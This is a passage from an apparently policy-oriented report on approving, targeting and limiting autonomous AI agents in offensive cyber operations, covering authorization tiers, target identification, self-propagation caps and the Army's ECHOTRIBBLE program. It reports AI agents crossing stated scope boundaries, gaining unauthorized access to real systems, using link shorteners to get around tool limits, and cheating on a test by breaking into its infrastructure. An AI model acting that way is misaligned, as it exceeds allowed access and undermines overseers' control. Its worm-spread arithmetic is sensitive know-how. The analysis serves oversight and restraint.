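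Agents make delegation more attractive, because weeks of consultation are harder to justify when the intrusion itself may take hours. They also make delegation riskier. The number of trained operators used to limit how much a commander could do under a standing authority, but a commander with agents could run a hundred operations under the same authority. A standing authority for agents should therefore limit how many may run at once as well as what they may do.

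### Senior approval for high-risk agents

The researchers who defined the HACCA think a ban on such systems is unlikely to succeed in the near term, so they propose stricter authorization instead. A president or minister would approve high-risk offensive uses, much as many countries already handle covert action. Approval would depend on a documented risk assessment showing that the technical safeguards work and that the operation is legal. Selected legislative committees would receive classified briefings and annual reports, and could withhold funding. The researchers also want protected channels for staff to report strange behaviour by an agent, which is sensible because operators are likely to notice it before ministers do.

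One proposal is to borrow the assurance case from aviation and nuclear power. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an agent, it might combine evidence that the agent cannot take certain actions with evidence that its operators could stop it if it tried. A minister will not read the test logs, but can ask who checked the argument and what would make it fail.

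Under the proposal, agents sent to destroy physical systems would stay under human supervision at all times, with an immediate override. Yet the same researchers expect operators to run HACCAs mostly without regular contact, because messages sent back to them can expose an agent. Following the proposal would therefore mean never authorizing an agent to destroy machinery where it cannot be supervised. This would rule out using an AI successor to Stuxnet in an isolated plant, and some governments would reject the proposal for that reason alone.

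The table below combines this proposal with PPD-20, Daniel's rule and the tests from the earlier discussion of weapons. It does not describe any government's current rules.

| Intended effect | Standing authority? | Who approves the operation | Who decides during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying, such as copying a ministry's email | Yes, with an expiry date and a limit on the number of agents | A commander or agency head | An operator, before the agent enters a system with a new owner |
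| Reversible disruption, such as blocking a server for two days | Only against a named adversary | The defence secretary or another minister, after consulting the foreign ministry | A commander, before the disruption starts |
| Destruction of data or equipment | No | The president or a senior minister, with a written risk assessment and a report to the legislature | A senior officer, who approves the destructive step and can stop the agent throughout |

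An operation may need approval from a higher level than its intended effect suggests, because of its likely consequences. An agent that only reads files in a power company's control system is spying, but if the company finds it, the country's government may suspect preparations for a blackout. One of PPD-20's better features is that it would have required the president's approval for that operation if serious retaliation was likely.

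### What armed forces and intelligence agencies do now

In August 2026 Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of US Army Cyber Command, described how his command uses agents. A task force of about ten people, set up in April, builds agents for particular jobs, such as analysing a computer for signs of intrusion. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, the command has 17 "agentic mission elements" that search the Pentagon's own network every day. The command has avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost.

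Eubank said that "humans are all responsible for risk" and that the command had not "turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf". AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* quotes him as saying that people are "in and on the loop" as the command operates, defends and attacks. Each agent must qualify for its role before it works on a mission, where a person watches it.

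This public commitment is useful, but it doesn't specify which actions an agent needs human approval to take. A commander can be responsible for every risk without approving any action after launch, and "in and on the loop" covers two quite different arrangements. Most of the work Eubank described takes place on the military's own network, where the owner consents. He limited his statement to "right now, today" and said his staff discuss daily which risks an agent could be responsible for, so the commitment may change.

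The main argument for moving it, made at the same conference, is speed. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who is responsible for the Army's networks, said that the Army operates and defends its network at human speed while adversaries work "at machine speed", according to TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*. Speed is a much weaker reason for skipping approvals in an attack planned weeks ahead than in defending a network.

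Much less is public about intelligence agencies. Just Security mentions June 2026 reporting that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use its Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. That would differ from Army Cyber Command's choice, but it doesn't show who approves the model's actions.

### Private companies hacking for the US government

On 12 August 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a programme in which private American companies hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The White House memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), covers both spying and operations that disrupt or destroy. Companies propose operations, and two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review each proposal and approve it in writing before anyone acts. *Navigating the New Presidential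 Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* points out that, because of this requirement, the memorandum does not seem to let companies "hack back" on their own initiative.

The directors must approve each operation, which is stricter than giving a standing authority. They work for the government, not the company that hopes to be paid, although they run the programme and presumably want it to succeed. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

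That ceiling is higher than the one in PPD-20. Suppose a company wants to wipe a fraud ring's servers in a friendly country, and the operation is likely to cause a serious diplomatic dispute. PPD-20 would have required the president's approval, even for a law enforcement operation. Under the memorandum, the two directors could approve it after coordinating with departments including State.

The definition of a target is broad too. It includes any foreign group that commits cybercrime against American interests, unless the group is part of a foreign government or works wholly under its direction. When this is in doubt, the directors are to assume that the group is neither. If they are wrong, a private company may attack a foreign intelligence service, which may not believe that the attack was a mistake.

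A company that discovers it has exceeded the approved limits must stop and notify the programme's coordinating centre, which tells the Justice Department. The memorandum's examples of exceeding the limits all involve Americans or computers in the United States, but the rule covers other breaches too. A clinic in Portugal that shares a server with the criminals, however, is protected only if the approved plan protects it.

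The memorandum does not mention AI agents, so it neither authorizes nor excludes them. Using them would strain the approval process in particular. If companies used agents to prepare 20 proposals a day, the directors would need almost seven hours a day to spend 20 minutes on each. The memorandum directs the coordinating centre to use automation to streamline the programme where appropriate, and an overworked office might well use it to summarize proposals. The directors could then be approving an agent's plan based on a summary that another agent wrote.

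Just Security proposes eight safeguards for any use of AI in the programme. The right-hand column shows what the memorandum already provides.

| Proposed safeguard for AI operations | What the memorandum provides |
|---|---|
| Test each AI system on realistic, secure cyber ranges | Companies must show technical skill and past performance |
| Have senior officials certify that a system is fit for use, and political leaders that its use is appropriate, and tell Congress the outcome and reasons | The government vets companies, not their AI systems |
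| Monitor systems in real time, both in tests and in operations | Companies report on their activities |
| Build in ways to intervene, constrain or shut down, and train operators to use them | Companies must stop when they find they have exceeded the limits |
| Keep detailed, tamper-proof logs | No specific rule on logs |
| Allow only targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk | Any group that meets the definition |
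| Set stronger penalties for breaches, negligence and recklessness | The government may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract |
| Report operations that exceed their limits to congressional committees, and publish as much as possible | Notice goes to the coordinating centre and the Justice Department |

Certification is the most useful addition because it separates the question of whether an agent is fit to carry out an operation from the question of whether the operation is a good idea. A single signature tends to merge the two. Certification should lapse when the company changes the model. But none of the proposal's eight safeguards requires a person to approve particular actions. Monitoring and a shutdown switch put a human on the loop, so an agent could still destroy data before its supervisor could object.

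The directors had until 11 October to establish operating procedures. But Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, argues that executives at companies able to act at scale are unlikely to accept such poorly defined legal and operational risks. If he is right, the programme will depend on smaller firms. A $1 million bond is a more serious threat to these firms, but they may also find it harder to afford thorough testing of an agent.

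### Limits that AI suppliers set

A supplier can also refuse a use that the government has approved. In the February 2026 dispute over Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon wanted permission to use the model for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. Neither limit banned hacking, so the later reports about Mythos and the National Security Agency do not necessarily mean that Anthropic had abandoned the limits.

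In June the president issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), a general rule that names no company. It directs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no supplier can block, disable or degrade an AI system that their personnel depend on. Suppliers also may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with this policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

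There is a good argument for part of this. A company that cuts off an agent halfway through an intrusion could leave the agent's operators unable to clean up, and an adversary might find a way to use the company's off switch. The rule on unapproved changes also helps with control, much as fixing the model version does in a penetration-testing contract.

But the rule removes an outside check. Anthropic stopped GTG-1002 because it could see how the group used Claude and could cut off the group's accounts. A supplier to a classified network may be unable to do either. If the agency agrees, the supplier can still write a limit into the contract, but it might never learn of a breach, and it could lose the contract if it tried to enforce the limit.

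The memorandum does require AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that the government can monitor them and take corrective action. It does not require anyone to approve an agent's actions, and it leaves open whether a model's refusal of a destructive command counts as the supplier preventing its use. If agencies decide that it does, they will ask for versions that do not refuse such commands, and will have to rely on the scaffold and their own officials to stop an agent.

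## Approving targets before and during an operation

The official who approves an operation must also decide which machines the agent may act against. Suppose a minister has authorized an intelligence agency to disrupt a ransomware group. The agency could give its agent a closed list, such as the addresses of six servers it has traced to the group. It could describe a class, such as any server that runs the group's control program. Or it could set only a goal, such as stopping the group from collecting ransoms for a month, and let the agent choose the targets.

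### Lists, descriptions and goals

With a closed list, the minister can see what links each server to the group, who owns it and what else it does. A filter outside the model can enforce the list, and a reviewer can compare the list with the agent's log afterwards. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for human control that gives a system full marks for predictability only if the people deploying it can list its targets in advance. But a closed list contains only servers the agency already knows about, so a group that moves its servers overnight escapes.

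A short list of approved targets can also cover far more addresses than anyone would check one by one before signing it. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reproduces the instructions for an agent on a live university network. The instructions list about a dozen address ranges and forbid testing anything outside them. Those ranges contain over 7,000 possible addresses.

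A minister who approves a described class of targets knows the test the agent will apply but not which machines will pass it. The agent can follow a group that moves, and can work in a network that nobody has mapped. The room for error depends on how distinctive the description is. Stuxnet checked for one Siemens program, which is a fairly narrow test. "Servers used by the group" leaves far more to interpretation, so the minister should ask how the agent performed in trials that included machines resembling the target. Nayak and colleagues base their standard on the target most likely to be civilian, which suits a class well because an average over a hundred servers would hide the one that a clinic relies on.

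A minister who approves only a goal knows the intended result, the agent's tools and its past behaviour. The agent may usefully find a target nobody had thought of, such as the account where the group collects its money, but it may equally decide to disable the payment company. Happe and colleagues explain that the agent behind the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was cheating on a test. It broke into the infrastructure behind the test to get the answer, which was an effective way to reach its goal, but nobody had approved that infrastructure as a target.

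Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during evaluations. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. One case occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed the relevant records. Someone who approves only a goal may therefore not learn which systems the agent targeted until months later. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that civilians already use goal-directed agents widely and that weak approval mechanisms are a documented failure.

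Listing the approved targets in an agent's prompt doesn't reliably keep it to them when the task is hard. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 security tasks that they could complete only by crossing a stated boundary. Depending on the model, agents crossed it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, where there is often a permitted way to succeed. Rewriting the boundary as formal rules of engagement made no consistent difference.

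A closed list of targets, enforced outside the model, is the best default for disruption. Approving a class of targets is easier to justify for spying, or when targets move faster than officials can update a list. Approving a goal alone is defensible only inside a boundary that people have already fixed, such as a test range or a network that belongs entirely to the group.

### Why a machine is hard to identify

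*AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy West Point, points out that servers and network addresses have no clear visual or physical link to their users or function. Their use can also change without any outward sign.

The ransomware group's control program might share a server with the websites of 300 small shops, which would go offline if the agency disabled the whole server. If the group rents a cloud machine, one company owns the hardware, another may rent it out, and the group may have signed up under a false name. The group can give up the machine at any time, and the provider may then assign the same address to a school.

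Names and links can also mislead an agent. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) warns that an aggressive agent may follow a redirect, or look up a name, and end up on a machine outside its scope. An agent may also do this deliberately. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Checks therefore have to cover the address where the connection ends up as well as the first one.

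Hijacked civilian devices are even harder. The control program might run on a dentist's computer that the group has broken into. It would fit the agency's description exactly, even though its owner is another victim. The group may also route its traffic through a hotel's router, making the hotel appear to be the source.

Decoys are machines that defenders set up to attract and study intruders. In one experiment, AI attackers spent about 90% of their commands on decoys. Most decoys only waste an attacker's time, but the group could plant a copy of its program on a hospital's server and hope that the agency attacks it.

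For each machine, the approver's file should therefore state who owns the hardware, who rents it, who is using it now and what else depends on it, as well as the machine's address. Each answer needs a date and a source.

### Whether the route needs approval

An agent often has to pass through other systems to reach its target. Suppose one of the six servers accepts connections only from a bookkeeping firm's network, which the group has hijacked. The minister has approved an attack on the server, but the agent would have to enter the firm's network first.

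Some operators would say that approving the destination is enough. They cannot know the route in advance, and it may change several times in an hour. Passing through a computer usually does less harm than disabling it, and each request for permission takes time and may expose the operation.

But the bookkeeping firm has not agreed to any of this. Its computers may crash, and investigators who find traces of the agent there may suspect the firm. If the firm is in another country, that country's government may care little that the agent was only passing through.

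Some ScopeBench tasks limit how the agent may reach a target. In one, the agent may try to read a restricted support ticket through normal access but may not change the ticket's owner. The agent can read the ticket only by reassigning it to itself. An approval that named only the ticket would have permitted both methods.

Approving every machine on the route separately would be impractical, so it makes sense to approve each owner's machines together. The agent should need approval before it uses access that the owner has not given it. Ordinary internet traffic across other people's equipment needs no approval, and neither does using a public service as any customer could. One decision could then let the agent pass through all the bookkeeping firm's machines, but not copy the firm's data or make lasting changes.

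### Why most of an agent's choices can be wrong

Suppose the agency chooses a described class. Its agent can reach 10,000 machines at a hosting company, and 20 of them run the control program. The agent recognizes 95% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,980.

The agent finds 19 of the 20 targets. It also wrongly selects 1% of the other 9,980 machines, or about 100, so about 84% of the 119 or so machines it selects are errors. An official who had heard only that the agent recognizes 95% of targets would probably expect most of its choices to be correct.

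The cause is the rarity of true targets. If *p* is the share of machines that are true targets, *d* the share of those that the agent recognizes and *f* the share of other machines that it wrongly flags, the share of its choices that are correct is:

*p* × *d* ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

In this example, 16% of the agent's choices would be right. Recognizing all 20 targets would barely raise that share. *f* would have to fall from 1% to about 0.19% for half the choices to be right. For 95% to be right, the agent could flag only one wrong machine in the whole network.

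A person can help by confirming each choice, or by narrowing the search before the agent starts. In the table, a hypothetical officer detects 90% of the wrong choices and mistakenly rejects 5% of the true targets. In the narrowed search, people have already traced the group to a part of the network with 200 machines, including all 20 targets.

| Method | True targets selected | Wrong machines selected | Share of choices that are wrong |
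|---|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 19 | 100 | 84% |
| The officer approves everything in the agent's report | 19 | 100 | 84% |
| The officer checks a separate source | 18 | 10 | 36% |
| The same, but half the errors look right in that source too | 18 | 55 | 75% |
| The agent alone, in the narrowed search | 19 | 2 | 9% |
| The narrowed search, then the officer with a separate source | 18 | 0.2 on average | 1% |

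In this example, narrowing the search during planning helps more than confirmation does. According to the Lieber Institute, people generally remain in the loop during planning, but their oversight weakens during target selection. The figures are a little optimistic, because machines in the same part of a network may resemble one another, and the agent might flag more than 1% of the machines that aren't targets.

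The officer repeats the agent's mistake when both rely on the same evidence. Suppose the agent mistakes a legitimate backup program for the control program and reports "control program found" on 60 machines. The officer cannot catch the error by reading the report more carefully and would need the hosting company's records, intercepted traffic or a copy of the program that a different tool has examined. All of these can be misleading at once if the group has planted false evidence.

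Confirming 119 machines at five minutes each would take about ten hours, so fatigue is an obvious danger. Officers may also check less carefully when the agent is more accurate. An officer who rejects five of every six of the agent's choices has good reason to stay alert, but if only one in a hundred is wrong, the officer may approve dozens in a row and stop looking properly.

### Whether software can judge better than tired people

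Software can check the hundredth machine as thoroughly as the first, and it can compare far more records than an officer could read. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* proposes a checking model that always gives the same verdict on the same system and scope. That consistency is useful in an audit, but it also means that one error can affect every similar machine, whereas a tired officer's mistakes are likely to be more scattered.

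The best evidence comes from tests of whether software can tell that an agent has left its scope. In ScopeBench, an AI reviewer read complete records of the agents' runs, and an expert then checked 100 of the records without seeing the reviewer's verdicts. The reviewer caught all 36 violations that the expert found, but also flagged 14 runs that the expert considered acceptable. In a separate set of 100 runs, five human experts agreed unanimously on only 68.

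This result is impressive, but the reviewer was working after the event and had a detailed guide to what counted as a violation in each task. Nobody could write such a guide for an unfamiliar network. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) had models check individual actions before they ran. The best model scored 0.66 on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, against an expert benchmark of 0.78. The researchers also point out that people tire of permission requests and begin accepting them without understanding them.

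So software may well judge targets better than an exhausted officer, but neither experiment compared the two. Neither tested the harder part of choosing a target, which is working out who is really using a rented server. Until there is better evidence, the software should be able to reject a target by itself, but any target it accepts should also need a person's approval. The agency would then lose a target whenever the software wrongly rejected one, but the officer could still catch problems the software missed.

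### Exclusions, new networks and expiry dates

Whichever method the agency uses, it can add rules for situations that the approver did not foresee. These matter most when the agent loses contact with its operators. An agent that runs on the agency's own server and sends commands into the target network cannot act there if the connection breaks, but one that runs inside the target network can carry on. In that case, the rules and the program that enforces them must also be inside the target network.

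One rule bars the agent from choosing certain categories of target, even if they match the description it was given. Hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems are the usual candidates, as in the proposed state pledges. The agent can follow this rule without contacting its operators, but it has to recognize a hospital when it finds one. If 40 of the 10,000 machines belong to a clinic and the agent recognizes 95% of those 40, the rule doesn't protect the other two.

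Some researchers have suggested a digital emblem, a verifiable electronic mark that would work like the red cross on an ambulance. It is unclear how hospitals would apply it or whether agents would recognize it. A safer rule is to exclude every machine whose owner is unknown, but this would rule out many real targets, particularly those the group rents under false names.

Nayak and colleagues would allow civilian targets only if the legislature authorizes any deployment whose parameters include them. The legislature decides before launch, so losing contact with the agent later does not affect its decision. The weakness is that parameters can include civilian targets without mentioning them. For example, "any server running the control program" would include a dentist's computer that runs the program.

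A different rule requires fresh approval whenever the agent finds a new network. The checking model described above would compare each newly found system with the scope and refer doubtful cases to a person. For example, if the scope excludes a server called "staging" and the agent finds one called "internal-staging", the model might put the chance that the new server is in scope at 55%, which is too uncertain for software to decide alone.

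An agent that has lost contact cannot get approval to enter a new network, and it should treat silence as a refusal. It would then stay in the networks it already has permission to enter, and the operation might fail. Planners will be tempted to avoid this by approving "any connected network" in advance, which would defeat the rule. They could instead approve a few named networks as alternatives, after checking who owns them. The rule also works poorly in a shared cloud, where another customer's machine may not appear to be on a new network.

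Approvals that expire work best when operators lose contact with the agent, because the agent needs only a clock to apply them. Stuxnet, for example, had a built-in end date of 24 June 2012. The agent should also have a maximum running time, in case the clock on a compromised computer is wrong. How long an approval should last depends on how quickly the facts about the target change. A few hours may be long enough for a rented server, but an approval for an industrial controller could last longer because the controller may stay in the same factory for years.

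An expiry date mainly protects people who acquire a machine or an address after the approval, such as the school that gets the group's old address. That protection lasts only if someone checks the owner and user of each machine again before renewing the approval. An expiry date does not prevent a bad choice in the first hour.

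## Limiting how far an agent may spread by itself

An expiry date limits how long an agent runs, but an agent that copies itself can reach many machines before that date. Self-propagation takes decisions away from people faster than anything else an agent does. If a single agent picks the wrong server, a supervisor may still catch its next mistake. Once it has copied itself, both agents may choose targets, damage something or copy themselves again. The same number of supervisors then has more decisions to check with each new copy.

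A program does not have to be clever to spread out of control. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that warnings about AI in cyberspace have focused on a future superintelligence with its own aims, and have neglected cyberspace itself and the AI that already exists. The best-known cases of software spreading out of control support this criticism, since they involved no AI.

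### Four programs that spread too far

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, which is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Its one limit was that it checked each machine for a running copy and normally stayed away if it found one. Morris worried that administrators would fake a positive result, so he had the worm copy itself anyway in one of every seven such cases. He badly underestimated how often the copies would check. Machines filled up with copies and stopped working, and within 24 hours the worm had infected thousands of computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

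Stuxnet had much better limits. Its check for a Siemens program kept the damage narrow, and nobody has confirmed damage at any plant other than Natanz. Its limits on spreading worked less well. A copy on a removable drive could infect at most three computers, yet by late September 2010 the security firm Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, about 40% of them outside Iran. Stuxnet's built-in end date came two years after researchers discovered it.

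WannaCry, which the US and British governments attribute to North Korea, locked files for ransom on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017. It disrupted around a third of the NHS trusts in England. It had no known limit on where it could spread, but before running, it looked up an unregistered web address and would stop if it got an answer. The check may have been only a way to avoid analysis. About seven hours after the attack began, a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered the address to study the program and found that he had halted it. Copies on machines that could not reach the address kept running.

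NotPetya, which the US and British governments blame on Russian military intelligence, followed in June 2017. It was released through an accounting program used by companies that do business in Ukraine. That starting point was the only real limit on where it spread, and it limited only the first infections, because many of those companies had offices elsewhere on the same network. NotPetya brought down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. It also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, and forced the Danish shipping company Maersk to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion.

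### How copies multiply

If every copy makes *r* more, the total after *n* generations, including the original, is:

(*r*ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) ÷ (*r* − 1)

Suppose each copy makes three more, and each generation takes ten minutes.

| Time since launch | Generations | Total copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 40 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 1,093 |
| 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 | 88,573 |

A supervisor who steps in after half an hour has 40 machines to deal with, and one who steps in after an hour has 1,093. About two-thirds of the copies always belong to the newest generation, so whenever the supervisor looks, most of them have existed for less than ten minutes. A limit of three generations would have held the total at 40, however long the supervisor took.

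If an officer had to approve every copy and needed five minutes per decision, the agent could make at most 12 new copies an hour. The total would then grow by a steady amount instead of multiplying. This is a strong restraint, so anyone who wants fast spread will resist it.

If *r*, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is below one, the spread dies out. When *r* is 0.5, the expected total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or two, including the original. Controls therefore don't have to stop every copy. If *r* starts at three, blocking 60% of the copying lowers it to 1.2, and the expected total still grows without limit. Blocking 70% lowers it to 0.9, for an expected total of ten.

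This is encouraging only if the average is right, and *r* depends on the network as much as on the software. A figure of 0.5 might come from nine test networks where the agent made no copies and a tenth where each copy made five. The machines in the tenth network probably share a weakness, so the number of new copies would grow fivefold every generation. Testers who report only the average would hide the result from that network, which is the most important one.

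Stuxnet limited each infected drive to three computers but did not limit the number of generations. By the same formula, that allows 88,573 copies in ten rounds. This figure is close to Symantec's count only by coincidence, because Stuxnet also spread inside local networks, where the cap did not apply.

### Limits an official could set

An official could require the agent to get approval before entering each new network. This lets a person decide whether it should continue at the point where the victims are likely to change. But one approval may cover an enormous network. Somebody who approved "Maersk's network" because of an office in Ukraine would have approved 45,000 PCs around the world. An agent that has lost contact also has no way to get approval.

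Caps on numbers are easier to understand. A cap on total copies is hard to enforce when copies lose contact, because they must share a count. A cap on generations works without contact, because it depends only on how many generations separate each copy from the original. Three generations produce a total of 40 agents, counting the original, if each agent makes three copies, but 8,421 if each makes 20. An official should therefore cap both the number of generations and the number of copies each agent may make, so that anyone can calculate the worst case before launch. These caps don't control which machines the agent reaches, and those may include a machine in a clinic.

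An expiry date stops any copies still running when the date comes, which helps with forgotten copies but does little against fast-spreading ones. Even a one-day limit would not have saved the Ukrainian bank. Anyone who captures a copy can also alter it to remove the expiry date, and each additional copy makes capture more likely. WannaCry and NotPetya both used an attack tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency, so there is precedent for others reusing a state's software.

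Designers could also allow the agent to copy itself only onto machines it recognizes as part of the target. Stuxnet successfully used a similar check to decide what to damage. A check that limits copying has to be more accurate, because each mistaken copy can make more. Suppose each copy examines 100 machines outside the target and wrongly accepts 1% of them. On average it makes one copy outside the target, which is exactly the threshold for continued spread. If it examines 300, it makes three on average, and the agent keeps spreading outside the target even though the check is right 99% of the time. A single agent that does not copy itself would make a limited number of mistakes at the same error rate, because it would run out of machines to check.

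A ban on self-propagation is the simplest rule to state. It preserves the operator's ability to stop all of an agent's activity from one place. It does little to limit the agent's reach, because the agent could still control a thousand machines from the operator's own server without copying itself to any of them. A ban would also make some isolated networks unreachable, and states that want to reach those networks are unlikely to agree to it.

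### Proposals for responsible offense

In *Responsible Cyber Offense*, Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021) assume that states will keep hacking one another, and propose technical norms to make this hacking less reckless. They want worms to have clear boundaries on where they can go and a kill switch the operator can always use. A worm should also examine its surroundings to avoid acting against prohibited targets. States should test their tools on simulated networks first, and log what operators do so that others can review it.

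Their examples of good and bad conduct are two spying campaigns. In the SolarWinds operation, Russian hackers gained access to thousands of organizations through a software supplier, then disabled almost all of their backdoors, or hidden ways in, without using them. Chinese hackers who attacked Microsoft Exchange servers put backdoors on any vulnerable server they could find, with passwords so easy to guess that ransomware gangs could follow them in. The Russians were no less intrusive towards the victims they kept, but somebody had decided to let most of the others go, and software that copies itself without limits gives nobody the chance to make that decision.

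Outsiders can sometimes check whether an attacker followed a norm about spread, which gives such norms an advantage over promises of human approval. Evidence that an officer approved a step stays in the attacker's logs, but a program that spreads leaves copies with its victims, and researchers can examine the limits written into them, as they did with Stuxnet's end date. Adams and colleagues similarly think that proper technical analysis can identify reckless behaviour in general. AI agents weaken this advantage somewhat, because an investigator can read a fixed rule in captured software but cannot read off what a language model would have done next. Investigators may also have nothing to examine if the copies delete themselves.

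Adams and colleagues also argue that in almost all cases "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm". By "smarter" they mean that the worm checks more conditions before acting. Stuxnet's record on damage supports their claim, but the claim is much less certain for AI agents.

ScopeBench's agents were capable models, but they often crossed stated boundaries. A capable agent may recognize a hospital even if no rule describes it, but it may also find a way around the rules it was given. The check on copying should therefore run separately from the model pursuing the goal.

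### The US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE program

The US Army is trying to buy AI agents that spread through an adversary's systems. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), an investigation based partly on documents obtained by The Intercept, describes an Army Cyber Command program called ECHOTRIBBLE. Its agents would "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling them temporarily or permanently, or deleting them. A question-and-answer document for contractors describes the program as "primarily focused" on offensive missions.

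Slides from a June 2026 event for vendors give an example, which Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) describes in its summary of the investigation. The software starts on one laptop, finds three other devices on the network (a Windows 11 PC, an iPad and an Apple desktop computer) and builds a separate replica to suit each. If each replica made three more, the total would follow the table above.

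The tailoring matters for control because each replica is a somewhat different program. Testing the laptop version proves little about whether the iPad version stays within the same limits. If the agent writes these versions itself during an operation, nobody will have tested them. Developers could avoid this by preparing a fixed set of versions and testing each one before launch.

The documents say the software "must operate with minimal human oversight" and mention "predefined triggers". Bot Mutiny describes these triggers as initial settings for what and where to attack. The public notice quoted in MadRobot's *The US Army wants AI agents that hack its enemies* (2026) instead applies them to copying, asking for "safe, rule-bound propagation" that happens only on "configured conditions or predefined triggers". The triggers may well do both. The notice at least shows that the Army wants some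 limit on spread, but how strict that limit is depends on how the triggers are worded. A trigger could let the software copy itself to any Windows PC on a network, or only to a single machine identified by its serial number.

Experts who spoke to Biddle were alarmed. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who founded a group campaigning for a moratorium on AI development, called it "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous systems a mandate to neutralize threats, and pointed out that AI systems have knowingly attacked unintended targets. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security firm and used to work in cybersecurity for the US government, asked what path an agent would take to its target. It might go through an American water utility where the adversary had set up its controls, and disable the utility too. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation said that current public AI lacks the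 knowledge of the world that a soldier uses to recognize when an action is a bad idea.

Anderson's question becomes harder to answer once an agent copies itself, because an official would have to consider the path of every copy. Krueger's warning is difficult to dismiss because agents have recently broken into other companies' systems, although those agents were not running under limits designed for a military operation.

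Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage, though it may still have safeguards. DefenseScoop reported that the command's leader gave an assurance in August that people remain responsible for all risk, but that assurance was about agents already in use, mostly on the Pentagon's own network.

The program is at an early stage. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, reports that companies submitted 65 white papers, five companies gave presentations, and the organizers picked one unnamed company's bid on 8 October. In the June slides, the prototype was due around 23 November, about six months after work was to start. There was still no contract in October, so that date was probably optimistic.

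### Networks that operators cannot contact

Self-propagation is militarily useful because some valuable networks are air-gapped, meaning disconnected from other networks. Once an agent is inside one, its operators cannot tell it which machine to enter next, so it must continue by itself or stop. The Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to work in "contested, air-gapped, or cloud-native systems". *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Biddle comparing the software to a worm that hops between devices until it finds its target, including on air-gapped systems. Stuxnet showed that this can work when it damaged centrifuges in an isolated plant without commands from an operator.

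But this reason covers much less than the Army is asking for. Cloud systems are connected almost by definition, so operators can usually contact an agent there and approve each new copy. On a contested network, where an enemy may cut the connection, the agent can often wait for it to come back. The operation may miss its chance while the agent waits. That is a real loss, but a different problem from having no way to communicate at all.

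Even for isolated networks, Stuxnet is mixed evidence for letting an agent spread by itself. After the program's discovery in 2010, Symantec found an earlier version with far fewer ways of spreading. The later versions spread more aggressively, which gave the developers more reach, but one of them led to the discovery. The developers then had no control over who could study their work.

Isolation also rules out one of the safeguards that Adams and colleagues propose, a kill switch that works at all times. The Army asks for a "master kill switch" and an undo function for agents that defend its own network, according to DefenseScoop, but an agent in an air-gapped plant could not receive a shutdown command. Its limits must already be in place when it arrives and must work without outside help.

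A sensible compromise would treat getting into the isolated network and spreading within it as separate decisions. Getting in often means passing through computers that belong to suppliers or employees, so people should choose the route and approve entry to each new owner's computers, even if this takes months. Self-copying is easier to justify inside a network that an official has named and that belongs entirely to the adversary's armed forces. It would still need caps on generations and on copies per machine, a short expiry time and a rule against entering any machine the agent cannot identify.

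The remaining danger is that an engineer takes an infected laptop home. A copy that no longer recognizes its surroundings should delete itself, but this check will sometimes fail. Even then, if each copy can make no more than three others and copying stops after three generations, the whole operation can reach at most 40 machines inside and outside the plant, provided the caps work. An official can weigh that number before approving the operation, whereas Stuxnet's limits gave its developers no such figure.

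## Setting the points at which an agent must not escalate without approval

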